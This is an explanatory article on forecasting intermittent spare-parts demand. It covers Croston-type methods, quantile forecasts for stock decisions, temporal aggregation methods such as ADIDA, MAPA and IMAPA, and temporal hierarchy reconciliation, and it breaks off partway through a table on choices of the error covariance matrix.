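# Combining forecasts across temporal aggregation levels, and simple averages versus estimated weights for quantile forecasts

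## Intermittent demand and the stock decision it feeds

Intermittent demand is demand that is zero in many periods and varies in size when it occurs. Spare parts usually sell this way, as do many slow-selling shop products when sales are recorded daily. Such items sell little, but *Intermittent demand forecasting* (Babai, Syntetos and Teunter, 2014) cites estimates that they make up as much as 60% of the value of a firm's stock. Forecasters can get more out of such sparse data by adding months up into quarters or years, where a trend or seasonal pattern may show, and by combining the forecasts of several methods. The forecast is then used to decide how many units to hold.

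Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) stocks thousands of parts, such as valves, diodes, screws and cables, that are needed in only about one month in ten. Researchers have used a sample of 5,000 of them, with monthly demand from 1996 to 2002, as a test set for two decades. In *fable.intermittent*, Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) count zeros in 90% of the sample's months. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand* (Teunter and Duncan, 2006) reports that the average demand, excluding zeros, is 16 units and the largest is 1,330. Orders take nine months on average to arrive, and 24 months for some parts, so a planner needs to forecast lead-time demand, the total demand between placing an order and receiving it. For a part needed in one month in ten, the planner has to base that forecast on about eight months with any demand in seven years.

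### How sparse and how uneven

Two numbers describe a series of this kind. The average demand interval (ADI) is the mean number of periods from one demand to the next, so an item that sells every month has an ADI of 1. The squared coefficient of variation (CV²) is the variance of the non-zero demands divided by the square of their mean. Suppose demand over nine months is 5, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0. There are three demands in nine months, so the ADI is 3. The three demands have a mean of 3 and a variance of 8/3, so CV² is about 0.30.

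Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, set the cutoffs now in common use, 1.32 for ADI and 0.49 for CV², and used them to classify 3,000 series from the car industry.

| Class | ADI | CV² | Car-industry series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | up to 1.32 | up to 0.49 | 1,271 |
| Erratic | up to 1.32 | above 0.49 | 441 |
| Intermittent | above 1.32 | up to 0.49 | 974 |
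| Lumpy | above 1.32 | above 0.49 | 314 |

The cut-offs come from comparing Croston's method, the standard forecast for such series, with a later correction of it. Syntetos and his co-authors derived the theoretical mean squared error of each method when demand arrives at random, and looked for the point where one error becomes larger than the other. Above either cut-off, the corrected version has the smaller theoretical error. Below both, neither method is always more accurate, and they assigned that region to Croston's method because its error there was usually smaller or only slightly larger. The cut-offs therefore mark where the preferred method changes at commonly used smoothing constants, and 1.32 is not a natural break in demand.

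As a rule for choosing methods the scheme has had modest success. Kourentzes (2014), in *On intermittent demand model optimisation and selection*, found that picking a method for each series by its past errors did about as well as picking by theory of this sort, and not substantially better than using one method throughout. The classes survive mainly as description. The median RAF part has an ADI of 10.5 and the median CV² is 0.46, which is intermittent and close to the border with lumpy. (Outside this scheme most authors say "intermittent" for both of the high-ADI classes.)

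### Croston's method, SBA and TSB

Simple exponential smoothing, the usual way to track a series' level, moves the forecast a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. On a series of mostly zeros, the forecast is highest just after a sale and then falls until the next one. Planners tend to reorder just after a sale, and the textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* warns that they will then order too much.

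In 1972 J. D. Croston proposed smoothing two things separately, the size of the demands and the interval between them. Write $z'$ for the smoothed size and $T'$ for the smoothed interval. In a month without demand neither changes. In a month with a demand of size $z$, arriving $T$ months after the last one, the forecaster updates both:

$$z' \leftarrow z' + \alpha(z - z'), \qquad T' \leftarrow T' + \beta(T - T'), \qquad \text{forecast} = \frac{z'}{T'}$$

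A part that sells 10 units every 10 months gets a forecast of 10 units divided by 10 months, or one unit a month. The usual advice is to keep both smoothing constants between 0.05 and 0.2.

When demand arrives at random, this ratio is too high on average because the estimated interval is in the denominator. If the true interval is 10 months, an estimate of 5 doubles the forecast, while an estimate of 15 cuts it by only a third. The Syntetos-Boylan approximation (SBA) multiplies Croston's forecast by $1 - \beta/2$, so with β at 0.1 the part's forecast drops from 1 to 0.95. Babai and colleagues show that SBA has a small downward bias, but this is generally smaller than Croston's upward bias, and SBA's variance is lower.

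Neither version reacts when demand stops for good, since without a sale there is no update. Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues (2013), in *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing*, mention a company that ran Croston's method and had to bolt on a rule of its own: after two years without demand, forecast zero. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011), in *Intermittent demand*, dealt with this by replacing the interval with $p'$, the estimated probability of a demand in any one month. Their method, TSB, updates that probability every month, with $p$ equal to 1 if the part sold and 0 if it did not:

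$$p' \leftarrow p' + \beta(p - p'), \qquad \text{forecast} = p'z'$$

Each month without a sale now multiplies the forecast by $1 - \beta$. With β at 0.1, two years without a sale reduce a forecast of one unit to 0.08, which is fairly fast for a part that normally sells once in ten months. Because TSB updates every month and Croston's method only after a sale, Babai and colleagues calculate that, at this rate of sale, TSB needs a β about ten times smaller to adapt at the same pace. With β at 0.01, the forecast after the same two years would still be 0.79, so the choice of β largely determines how quickly TSB writes a part off.

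All three methods give a flat forecast, one with the same value for every future period, because they estimate the current size and rate of demand but have no term for how either will change. A new observation can only raise or lower the forecast for all periods equally. ETS, a family of exponential smoothing models with error, trend and seasonal components, can add a slope and a repeating seasonal pattern. Those patterns have to be visible in the data, though, and in *Elucidate structure in intermittent demand series*, Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos found ETS less accurate than TSB on the monthly RAF series.

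### From a forecast to a stock level

A forecast of average demand, such as one unit a month, is not enough to decide how much stock to hold. *Count data and intermittent demand* compares an item that sells one unit every 10 weeks with one that sells ten units every 100 weeks. Both average 0.1 units a week, but a planner would stock them differently. The planner also needs the distribution of lead-time demand and the costs of holding too much or too little stock.

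Let every unit left over cost $c_1$ and every unit short cost $c_2$. Suppose the planner holds $q$ units and is considering one more. With probability $F(q)$, lead-time demand is no more than $q$, and the extra unit sits on the shelf at a cost of $c_1$. Otherwise it meets a demand and saves $c_2$. It is worth adding as long as the expected saving exceeds the expected cost:

$$c_2\,(1 - F(q)) > c_1 F(q), \quad\text{that is,}\quad F(q) < \frac{c_2}{c_1 + c_2}$$

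The best stock is the smallest $q$ at which $F(q)$ reaches $\tau = c_2/(c_1+c_2)$. Choosing it is called the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. The best stock is a quantile of demand, so the planner needs a quantile forecast, which is the value that demand should stay at or below with probability τ. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 9$, τ is 0.9. *Combining Probabilistic Forecasts of Intermittent Demand* (Wang, Kang and Petropoulos, 2023) uses this pair of costs along with (1, 4) and (1, 19), which put τ at 0.8 and 0.95.

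Now suppose the part has a 0.1 chance of selling in any month, independently of other months, and always sells 10 units at a time. Over a single month the chance of no demand is 0.9, so at τ = 0.9 the smallest optimal stock is zero. Over a nine-month lead time, the chance of no sales is 0.39, of at most one sale 0.77, and of at most two 0.95. The 0.9 quantile is therefore two sales, or 20 units, although mean lead-time demand is only 9. Holding 20 units has an expected cost of 17.2. A planner who forecast the mean perfectly and stocked that amount would face an expected cost of 34.9, about twice as much.

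The newsvendor buys stock once and then bears the cost of any surplus or shortage, whereas the RAF repeatedly restocks to a fixed level. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos cite work by Trapero and colleagues in which performance under the two policies is linearly related, provided that nothing unusual disrupts supply and customers wait for unmet orders. It is reasonable to assume that customers will wait for a specialised aircraft part with no other supplier, but less so for goods in a shop. Wang and colleagues, who work with Walmart data, count a shortage as a lost sale.

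### Scoring the forecast

The standard score for a quantile forecast is the pinball loss. If the forecast is $q$ and demand turns out to be $y$,

$$L_\tau(q, y) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

At τ = 0.9 a unit of under-forecast costs 0.9 and a unit of over-forecast 0.1, the same nine-to-one ratio as in the planner's costs. That is no accident. Since $(c_1+c_2)\tau = c_2$ and $(c_1+c_2)(1-\tau) = c_1$,

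$$c_1 \times \text{overstock} + c_2 \times \text{shortage} = (c_1 + c_2) \times L_\tau(q, y)$$

If the planner holds 20 units and demand is 30, the shortage of 10 costs 90 and the pinball loss is 9. If demand is zero, the 20 leftover units cost 20 and the pinball loss is 2. In both cases, the cost is ten times the pinball loss.

The stock cost that Wang and colleagues report has exactly this form, so it is a quantile score in other units. They compute it day by day, with no lead time to add up over. A method that does well on it has produced good daily quantiles at one τ, which is useful to know but is not separate evidence about how a warehouse would run. (One formula in their paper prints the two pinball weights the wrong way round. Their cost function has them in the standard order.)

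Other measures evaluate the whole forecast distribution. Let $f(k)$ be the forecast probability that demand is exactly $k$, and $F(k)$ the forecast probability that it is $k$ or less. Lower is better for the three scores.

- Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and outcomes: events with a forecast probability of 0.9 should happen nine times in ten.
- The log score is $-\log f(y)$, which becomes very large when demand takes a value that the forecast had all but ruled out.
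- The Brier score is $\sum_k f(k)^2 - 2f(y)$, and it takes no account of how near the likely values were to the actual one.
- The discrete ranked probability score (DRPS) is $\sum_k (F(k) - \mathbf{1}[y \le k])^2$, where the indicator is 1 if $y \le k$ and 0 otherwise, so that a near miss costs less than a distant one.

Forecasters disagree about whether to evaluate the whole forecast distribution. According to Wang and colleagues, Boylan and Syntetos argued that doing so can mislead and that upper quantiles suit inventory work better, while Kolassa replied that a single quantile may not be enough. For a planner who knows $c_1$ and $c_2$, only the quantile at τ affects the cost. The rest of the distribution matters when those costs are uncertain or when one forecast is used for several decisions.

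Absolute error, the most familiar measure, is a poor guide here. It is twice the pinball loss at τ = 0.5, so the median minimises it, and the median is zero when more than half the months have no demand. Teunter and Duncan illustrate this with a part that sells 10 units in one month out of ten. Forecasting zero every month gives an error of 10 in one month and none in the others, so the mean absolute error is 1. Forecasting the correct mean, one unit a month, gives an error of 1 in nine months and 9 in the tenth, so the mean absolute error is 1.8. Mean squared error ranks the two correctly, at 10 for the zero forecast and 9 for the mean. On the real RAF parts, however, Teunter and Duncan found that always forecasting zero beat every method they tried on squared error as well. This is probably because estimates based on a handful of sales are noisy.

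However, *All-zero forecasts for lumpy demand*, a factorial study of five methods, found that forecasting zero gave the lowest inventory cost for some lumpy demand. The newsvendor rule also makes zero the right stock whenever the chance of no lead-time demand is at least τ. For the part with the nine-month lead time, zero would be right only if a shortage cost less than about 0.63 times as much as a leftover unit, which is hard to imagine for an aircraft spare.

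By the same rule, a correct quantile forecast for monthly data with 90% zeros is zero for any τ up to 0.9, so scores at those levels are of little use for comparing methods. When Damato and colleagues tested eleven methods on the RAF parts, seven tied at τ = 0.5 with a scaled pinball loss of 0.316. At τ = 0.975, the eleven losses ranged from 0.396 to 0.492.

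## Forecasting at one aggregation level or averaging several

Adding up a part's monthly demand over longer periods gives a series with fewer zeros. In the RAF sample, 89.8% of months have no demand. If months are independent, a quarter has no demand with probability 0.898³ ≈ 0.72, and a year with probability 0.898¹² ≈ 0.27. The correct quantile forecast for monthly demand is zero at any τ up to about 0.9, but under independence the forecast for annual demand is above zero at any τ over about 0.27.

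This adding up is temporal aggregation, and the number of original periods in each block is the aggregation level, k. Block $i$ at level $k$ has the total

$$y_i^{[k]} = \sum_{t=(i-1)k+1}^{ik} y_t$$

Totals also vary less relative to their mean than single months do. The total over k independent months has k times the monthly mean but only √k times the monthly standard deviation. For the part that sells 10 units with a 0.1 chance each month, the standard deviation is three times the mean for monthly demand and 0.87 times the mean for annual demand.

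However, aggregation shortens the series. The 84 months of RAF data become 28 quarters or 7 years, and at the average rate of sale about two of the seven years have no sales. Annual data also lose the seasonal pattern, since every annual total contains each calendar month once, and this may make a slow trend easier to see. *Demand forecasting by temporal aggregation* (Kourentzes, Rostami-Tabar and Barrow, 2017) illustrates this with a monthly series that has a clear seasonal pattern and one outlier. In the quarterly data the outlier is smaller and the seasonal pattern is smoother. In the annual data the seasonal pattern is gone and a slight upward drift is visible, though only a few points support it.

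Adding months up creates no new data, however. The mean of the seven annual totals, divided by 12, is the mean of the 84 months. If demand for a part has a constant rate and the planner forecasts with the plain average, the choice of k makes no difference. Aggregation can help a method that overreacts to single months, or it can reveal a pattern that a model could not detect in the monthly data. Tests on spare parts have mostly examined whether it reduces overreaction.

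### Separate and overlapping blocks

The blocks can overlap. For example, a planner can move a 12-month window forward one month at a time and record each total. With blocks of k periods, a series of N periods gives N − k + 1 overlapping blocks, or N/k separate ones, rounded down.

| Block length | Chance of no demand | Separate blocks in 84 months | Overlapping blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.90 | 84 | 84 |
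| 3 months | 0.72 | 28 | 82 |
| 6 months | 0.52 | 14 | 79 |
| 9 months | 0.38 | 9 | 76 |
| 12 months | 0.27 | 7 | 73 |

The last column makes the method look better than it is, because neighbouring 12-month blocks share eleven months. The 73 blocks therefore contain far less information than 73 independent years would. The first and last months of the series also appear in fewer blocks than the rest.

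Rostami-Tabar, Babai and Syntetos (2021), in *To aggregate or not to aggregate*, worked out when either kind of block helps. They assumed that the planner uses simple exponential smoothing to forecast total demand over the next m periods, and derived the mean squared error of forecasting from the original series, from separate blocks of length m and from overlapping ones. The benefit of aggregation depends mainly on autocorrelation, the correlation between demand in one period and demand in earlier ones. When it is negative, so that high periods tend to follow low ones, overlapping blocks cut the error by up to 34% and separate blocks by up to 32%. With no autocorrelation, the gain reaches 13% but is close to zero for blocks of two periods. When autocorrelation is positive at every lag, both kinds of block make the forecast worse, because the latest observation is then the most useful and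 aggregation combines it with older ones.

They could check only the last of these cases on real data. Of the 48,000 monthly series in the M4 forecasting competition, a large public collection of business, economic and demographic data, 5,092 were long enough, and nearly all of those had strong positive autocorrelation. Aggregation made forecasts less accurate at every block length and every length of history. The formulas assume normally distributed shocks, but the squared error of a smoothing forecast depends only on variances and autocovariances, so the result for uncorrelated demand should carry over to a spare part that sells at random. Part of the gain from aggregation in that case arises because the smoothing starts from the first observation, and a twelve-month total is a much better starting value than a single month, though this advantage fades with long histories.

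Overlapping blocks beat separate ones most clearly when the history is short. When the task is instead to estimate the variability of demand over a block, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues cite work by Boylan and Babai in which overlapping blocks had the advantage unless the history was short. They also cite Porras and Dekker's study of a Dutch petrochemical complex, in which overlapping blocks gave better stock control than resampling past demand. The three methods described next, ADIDA, MAPA and IMAPA, use separate blocks.

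### ADIDA: aggregate, forecast, disaggregate

In 1994, Willemain and colleagues tried aggregation on a few intermittent series, turning daily data into weekly data. In 2011, Nikolopoulos and colleagues made it a general procedure, the Aggregate-Disaggregate Intermittent Demand Approach (ADIDA). The planner picks a level k and sums the monthly series into blocks of k months, counting back from the latest month and dropping any leftover months at the start. The planner then forecasts the next block with any method and divides that forecast by k to get a monthly figure, or keeps the total if the stock decision needs it.

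For example, a part might have monthly demand of 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 5 over a year. Simple exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.5, started at the first value, gives three different estimates of the monthly rate, depending on the aggregation level.

| Level | Block totals | Smoothed value after the last block | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | the twelve values above | 2.63 | 2.63 |
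| Quarters | 3, 0, 4, 5 | 3.875 | 1.29 |
| Half-years | 3, 9 | 6 | 1.00 |

The part sold 12 units in 12 months, an average of 1.00 a month. The monthly forecast is more than twice that because the series happens to end on a sale. The forecast was only 0.26 after eleven months, and smoothing then moved it halfway towards the final sale of 5. With weight α, a sale of size z in the latest block of k months adds αz/k to the monthly rate, so the final sale adds 2.5 when the planner works in months, 0.83 in quarters and 0.42 in half-years.

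Some of this steadiness comes from heavier smoothing rather than from the blocks. A weight of 0.5 per quarter discounts old demand at the same rate as a weight of 0.21 per month, and monthly smoothing with a weight of 0.21 ends the year at 1.44, most of the way from 2.63 to the quarterly forecast. A test that keeps the smoothing weight fixed while changing the aggregation level therefore also changes the amount of smoothing, so an apparent gain from aggregation may come from smoothing more.

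*Another look at estimators for intermittent demand* (Petropoulos, Kourentzes and Nikolopoulos) points out that Croston's method is in effect also a form of temporal aggregation, with blocks of varying length that each end at a sale. No block is empty, but the forecaster has to predict the lengths of the blocks as well as their totals. ADIDA fixes the length, so the forecaster has to predict only the totals, provided k is large enough to remove the zeros.

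### Choosing the level

For stock control, the natural aggregation level is the lead time plus the review period, which is the time between stock checks. The planner has to cover demand over that whole span, so the forecast for the next block can be used directly. Nikolopoulos and colleagues recommended this rule, but it leaves few observations. Seven years of data contain nine separate blocks of nine months, the average RAF lead time, and only three of 24 months, the lead time of the slowest orders.

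A planner can instead match k to the part's average demand interval, which removes most of the zeros, or try several levels and keep the one with the smallest past errors. On the RAF parts, Nikolopoulos and colleagues found that blocks of eight or nine months worked best on average, but the best level differs by part. Researchers have derived an optimal level for only a few simple demand processes. Very long blocks smooth away real changes in demand along with the noise.

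*The Granularity Paradox* (Moreira, 2026) seems to argue for long blocks in general. It claims that short blocks improve a model's fit to past data but worsen its long-range forecasts, because a model that feeds each forecast into the next must do so 365 times to forecast a year from daily data but only 12 times from monthly data. Moreira tested ten models on a single series, the value of Portuguese public contracts for IT services from 2012 to 2024. He ran them at six block lengths, from a day to a year, and measured the error in the total over a year. Holt-Winters, an exponential smoothing method with trend and season, had an error of 19% on monthly data and 426% on daily data. The error of a linear trend stayed between 16% and 17% at every block length. But the lowest error, 4.35%, came from a neural network on daily data.

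The paper explicitly excludes intermittent demand, and its mechanism hardly applies to the methods planners use for it. Croston's method, SBA and TSB forecast the same value for every future period, so errors don't compound. The formal argument considers a process in which each value is φ times the last plus noise, and a forecaster who overestimates φ by a small δ. Its conclusion that the error grows exponentially with the horizon holds only if φ + δ exceeds 1. With φ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the error peaks after about 13 steps at a quarter of the starting value and is practically zero by step 365. The paper also tests only one series, with one random seed for each neural network, which is weak evidence for a general rule about period length.

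### MAPA: averaging the components

If no one can reliably pick the best level, a forecaster can forecast at several levels and average the results. For the part above, the average of the three monthly rates is 1.64, which is better than 2.63 but worse than either of the other two. Averaging typically protects against choosing a bad level but is less accurate than choosing the best one.

Plain averaging causes trouble once the models at different levels contain different patterns. Suppose a monthly model puts December 40 units above the rest of the year, while an annual model, spread evenly over the months, has no December effect. Their average puts December 20 units up, half of what the only model able to see the season estimated. In 2014 Kourentzes, Petropoulos and Trapero proposed the Multiple Aggregation Prediction Algorithm (MAPA) to avoid this. It averages the level, the trend and the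 season separately and adds them together only at the end. Kourentzes and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Build a series at each level from 1 up to a year. Divide each block total by k, so that all the series are on the same monthly scale.
2. Fit an ETS model to each series on its own. The software may choose a model with a trend at one level and none at the next.
3. Extend each component into the future and return it to months by repeating values. At k = 2, a forecast of 2 then 4 becomes 2, 2, 4, 4. Convert any multiplicative component into an additive one.
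4. Average the levels across all K series, do the same for the trends, and average the seasons across the K′ series that can have one:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{l}^{[k]} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat{b}^{[k]} + \frac{1}{K'}\sum_{k} \hat{s}^{[k]}$$

For monthly data, only aggregation levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 can have a seasonal component. Blocks of any other length up to a year either don't divide the year evenly or cover all of it. The seasonal component is averaged over the five seasonal levels only, so December keeps its 40 units.

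Trends get harsher treatment. A series in which the software found no trend counts as a trend of zero, on the reasoning that its absence at one level is evidence against it at the others. This is sensible caution for ordinary sales data. On a series of mostly zeros it could cancel the benefit of aggregating, because a trend that shows only in the annual totals enters the average with eleven zeros and comes out at a twelfth of its size. (The procedure allows unequal weights, which could soften this.)

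MAPA has a good record on ordinary data. *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (Kourentzes, 2016) lists percentage errors on data from the M3 competition, the predecessor of M4. On monthly series, MAPA's error was 13.69%, compared with 14.45% for ETS on the original data and 13.85% for Theta, the best entry in the competition. On quarterly series, MAPA again beat ETS, 9.58% to 9.94%, but Theta's error was well below both at 8.96%.

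### IMAPA and the test on spare parts

The intermittent version, IMAPA, is much simpler. Petropoulos and Kourentzes (2015) introduced it in *Forecast Combinations for Intermittent Demand*. They considered seasonality generally absent from intermittent demand, so they averaged the forecasts themselves. At each level, the forecaster classifies the aggregated series by its ADI and CV². The forecaster uses simple exponential smoothing if no block is empty, Croston's method if some blocks are empty and CV² ≤ 2 − 1.5 × ADI, and SBA otherwise. The final forecast is the equal-weighted mean of the forecasts after dividing each by k.

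IMAPA combines flat forecasts, and dividing each by k spreads it evenly over the months, so the combined forecast is also flat. It cannot reflect any trend or seasonality in the quarterly or annual totals, although using those totals can give a steadier estimate of the average. Petropoulos and Kourentzes acknowledge that equal division assumes no repeating pattern, and suggest models with trend and seasonality as a next step once aggregation has removed the zeros.

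Their test used the RAF parts. They dropped any part with fewer than four non-zero blocks at some level, which removed the sparsest parts and left 3,810 of the 5,000. They fitted the forecasts on six years of data and tested them on the seventh. They compared forecasts from monthly data, from eight-month blocks, and from the average of all twelve levels from one month to a year. The measure closest to stock control was absolute periods in stock. It adds up the running total of forecast errors month by month through the year, so a unit ordered too early counts for more the longer it stays in stock. The figures are relative to each part's average demand, and lower is better.

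| Method | Monthly data | Eight-month blocks | Average of levels 1–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value repeated | 113.20 | 93.17 | 92.54 |
| Moving average of six blocks | 98.07 | 77.95 | 77.87 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 78.87 | 81.01 | 79.68 |
| Croston's method | 80.63 | 79.38 | 79.45 |
| SBA | 78.48 | 77.37 | 77.41 |

IMAPA itself scored 77.32, the lowest figure in the study. Averaging levels did about as well as using eight-month blocks, which earlier work by Nikolopoulos and colleagues had picked as the best level on this same data. The result is more impressive than it may seem because averaging did not rely on that hindsight.

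IMAPA's gains over SBA on monthly data were small. It lowered periods in stock by 1.5% and absolute error by 1.6%, from 1.724 to 1.696, while squared error barely changed, from 65.80 to 65.79. Bias improved most clearly, with SBA over-forecasting by 17.7% of average demand and IMAPA by 14.4%. The large gains in the table were for crude methods. A six-block moving average covers half a year of monthly data but four years of eight-month blocks, so aggregation helps it mainly by making it use a longer history. Croston's method and SBA, with smoothing constants fixed at 0.1, improved slightly. Simple exponential smoothing, the only method whose constant the software optimised for each series, got worse. This pattern would be expected if much of the benefit came from heavier smoothing, though the experiment was not designed to isolate that effect.

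Combining methods on the monthly data did not help. The average of Croston's method and SBA scored 79.54 and the average of all five methods 80.64, both worse than SBA alone. Petropoulos and Kourentzes attribute this to the forecasts lying on the same side of demand, since averaging two forecasts cancels error only when one is too high and the other too low. Suppose two methods forecast 0.8 and 1.0 units a month for a part that sells 10 at a time. Both are too high in a month with no sales and far too low in a month with a sale, so the absolute error of their average is just the average of their absolute errors. Forecasts from different levels differ more from one another, so averaging them can cancel more error. This argument concerns forecasts of the average rate, so methods with similar estimates of that rate may still give different estimates of the upper quantiles that determine stock.

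With year-long blocks, 1,627 of the 3,810 parts had sold in every one of the six years, and IMAPA used simple exponential smoothing for those. Six annual points are few, however, and the IMAPA function in the R package *Intermittent Time Series Forecasting* (Kourentzes, 2022) ignores any level with fewer than four blocks. By default it also stops at a level equal to the longest gap between sales, and it takes the mean across levels, with the median as an option. For the worked series above, the median of the three rates is 1.29 and the mean is 1.64, because the mean still includes a third of the monthly jump.

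The ranking held when Petropoulos and Kourentzes cut the history to three years and when they forecast three months ahead from a moving starting point. The interquartile range of IMAPA's absolute errors was also 18% narrower than SBA's.

### One best level or many

The eight-month level came from another study of the same parts, and few planners have such a study. Kourentzes and colleagues compared averaging across levels with two ways of choosing one level in advance. One sets the level equal to the forecast horizon. The other fits three simple demand processes to the series, picks the most likely one, and computes the level that theory gives for it. They averaged across levels with two versions of MAPA, one restricted to simple exponential smoothing and one that could choose any ETS model.

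The study used weekly data on 229 products of a British consumer goods manufacturer and 133 weekly series of calls to a media company's call centre. It also used 6,000 simulated series from twelve processes, six with a stable average and six with one that wanders. None of the series was intermittent. Any seasonality in the call data was removed beforehand, since no formula for the best aggregation level existed for seasonal series. The forecasts ran up to 13 periods ahead. The table gives mean absolute error relative to simple exponential smoothing on the original series, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

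| Forecast | Simulated, stable | Simulated, wandering | Manufacturer | Call centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS, original series | 0.989 | 0.980 | 1.011 | 1.005 |
| One level, equal to horizon | 0.974 | 1.353 | 0.999 | 1.121 |
| One level, estimated best | 0.974 | 1.170 | 0.999 | 1.080 |
| MAPA, simple smoothing only | 0.972 | 1.044 | 0.992 | 0.980 |
| MAPA, any ETS model | 0.963 | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.979 |

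Choosing one level did no harm when demand had a stable average, but otherwise it made forecasts much less accurate. Even on the stable series, where the formulas should have been most useful, the theoretically optimal level did not beat the simple horizon rule. With only 60 observations to fit, the software often misidentified the process and so chose the wrong level. MAPA avoided the large losses in accuracy and was the most accurate method on both real data sets, by 1% to 2%.

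MAPA was more accurate but also more biased. The average size of its bias was 6.5% larger than that of smoothing on the original data across the real series, and 25% larger in the call centre. When a planner adds up forecasts over a lead time, a steady bias accumulates while random errors partly cancel, so a 1% reduction in absolute error could easily come with worse stock control. The results also favour averaging in a setting where it is hard to choose a single level. A single level can do better when it shows a clear pattern, and the review *Forecasting* (2020) cites two studies in which this happened with strong seasonality.

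### Combining forecasts for the lead time

A planner who wants only the total over the lead time can forecast each month and add up the forecasts, forecast the next non-overlapping block, or forecast the next overlapping block. In *Forecasting for lead-time period by temporal aggregation*, Rostami-Tabar, Goltsos and Wang (2023) compared all three methods on 24,000 quarterly, 48,000 monthly and 4,227 daily series from the M4 data, with lead times from two days to a year. They made every forecast with ETS and again with ARIMA, a family of models based on autocorrelation.

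Adding up short-period forecasts was the most accurate method for almost half the series, and for up to 75% of the series in some daily groups. Forecasting with either kind of block was significantly less accurate overall. A simple average of the three methods did not help either. On monthly data, it was more accurate than the blocks but less accurate than adding up.

They then estimated weights, with a scheme that updates after every forecast. Let $\ell_s$ be the combination's weighted squared error at step $s$ and $\ell_s^j$ the squared error of route $j$. The scheme tracks how far each route has outperformed the combination so far,

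$$R^j = \sum_s (\ell_s - \ell_s^j), \qquad \eta^j = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_s (\ell_s - \ell_s^j)^2},$$

and sets each weight in proportion to $\eta^j \max(0, R^j)$. A route that has done worse than the combination gets no weight at all. On monthly data this beat every alternative, by most at a lead time of a year. On daily data it won at the longer lead times and adding up won at the shorter ones.

Estimated weights beat equal ones here, evidently because two of the three forecasts were usually worse than the third and the scheme, unlike the average, could drop them. The result may not extend far to spare parts. M4 series are not intermittent, and the long monthly ones are strongly autocorrelated, a condition in which Rostami-Tabar and colleagues found that blocks do harm. Blocks have a better chance of helping with a part that sells at random, but such a part gives a weighting scheme little to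 learn from. The error of a 12-month forecast is known only after 12 months, a delay that the description of the algorithm does not mention, and seven years of history contain only seven separate annual outcomes.

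## Reconciling the levels with a temporal hierarchy

IMAPA's flat monthly forecast leaves out any trend or seasonality, and it may not match the annual figure that a colleague is using to negotiate a supply contract. For example, the monthly forecasts might add up to 9 units over the next twelve months while the annual forecast is 14. *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman, Kourentzes and Petropoulos, 2017) addresses both problems. Its method accepts base forecasts of any shape, including those with trend or seasonality, and adjusts the forecasts at all levels together so that the short periods add up exactly to the long ones.

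### Seven totals from four quarters

A year of quarterly data has seven totals: one for the year ($A$), two for the half-years ($H_1$, $H_2$) and four for the quarters. These are the nodes of the temporal hierarchy. The four quarters determine all seven through a summing matrix S, which contains a 1 wherever a quarter belongs to a node:

| Row of S | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | $Q_3$ | $Q_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
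| Year, $A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First half, $H_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half, $H_2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First quarter, $Q_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second quarter, $Q_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third quarter, $Q_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth quarter, $Q_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the four quarters in a vector $b$ and all seven totals in a vector $y$,

$$y = Sb.$$

The forecaster fits a separate model at each level and collects the seven base forecasts in a vector $\hat{y}$. Actual demand always obeys the equation above, but base forecasts seldom do. The reconciled forecasts are

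$$\tilde{y} = SG\hat{y}.$$

G has four rows and seven columns. It turns the seven base forecasts into four quarterly forecasts, and S adds these up, so the result is coherent whatever numbers G contains. In the oldest method, bottom-up, G keeps the four quarterly base forecasts and multiplies the other three by zero.

For monthly data, the levels are blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12 months, the lengths that divide a year evenly, which makes 28 nodes. A planner with a nine-month lead time adds up the reconciled forecasts for the first nine months. For later years, the forecaster repeats the calculation with the same G.

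### Minimum-trace reconciliation

A good G should rely most on the base forecasts with the smallest errors. Let W be the covariance matrix of the seven base forecast errors. Its diagonal holds the error variance of each node, and the other entries show how far the errors of two nodes move together. The errors of the reconciled forecasts then have covariance matrix $SGWG'S'$. Minimum-trace reconciliation picks the G that makes the trace of this matrix, the sum of the seven error variances, as small as possible, under the condition that $SGS = S$. The condition means that forecasts which already add up stay as they are. It also ensures that unbiased base forecasts give unbiased reconciled ones. Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos credit Wickramasuriya and colleagues with the solution:

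$$G = (S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}$$

This is also the formula for weighted least squares. If W is diagonal, with error variance $w_j$ for node $j$, the reconciled quarters $b$ are the ones that minimise

$$\sum_j \frac{(\hat{y}_j - \text{sum of } b \text{ over node } j)^2}{w_j}.$$

Reconciliation can move a node further from its base forecast when the node's error variance is larger. Only the relative sizes of the variances matter, because multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the reconciled forecasts.

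The optimality result assumes unbiased base forecasts, but SBA and IMAPA both over-forecast the RAF parts. If the forecasts at every level are too high, making them add up will not bring them down.

### Choosing W

Nobody knows W in advance. The main choices differ in how much of it the forecaster estimates from past errors.

| Choice | Contents of W | Values to estimate, monthly data |
|---|---|---|
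| Identity | the same variance for every node | 0 |
| Structural scaling | the number of original periods in each node | 0 |
| Series variance scaling | one error variance per level | 6 |
| Hierarchy variance scaling | one error variance per node | 28 |
| Full sample covariance | every variance and covariance | 406 |
| Shrinkage | the full matrix with its covariances scaled down | 406 and a shrinkage factor |

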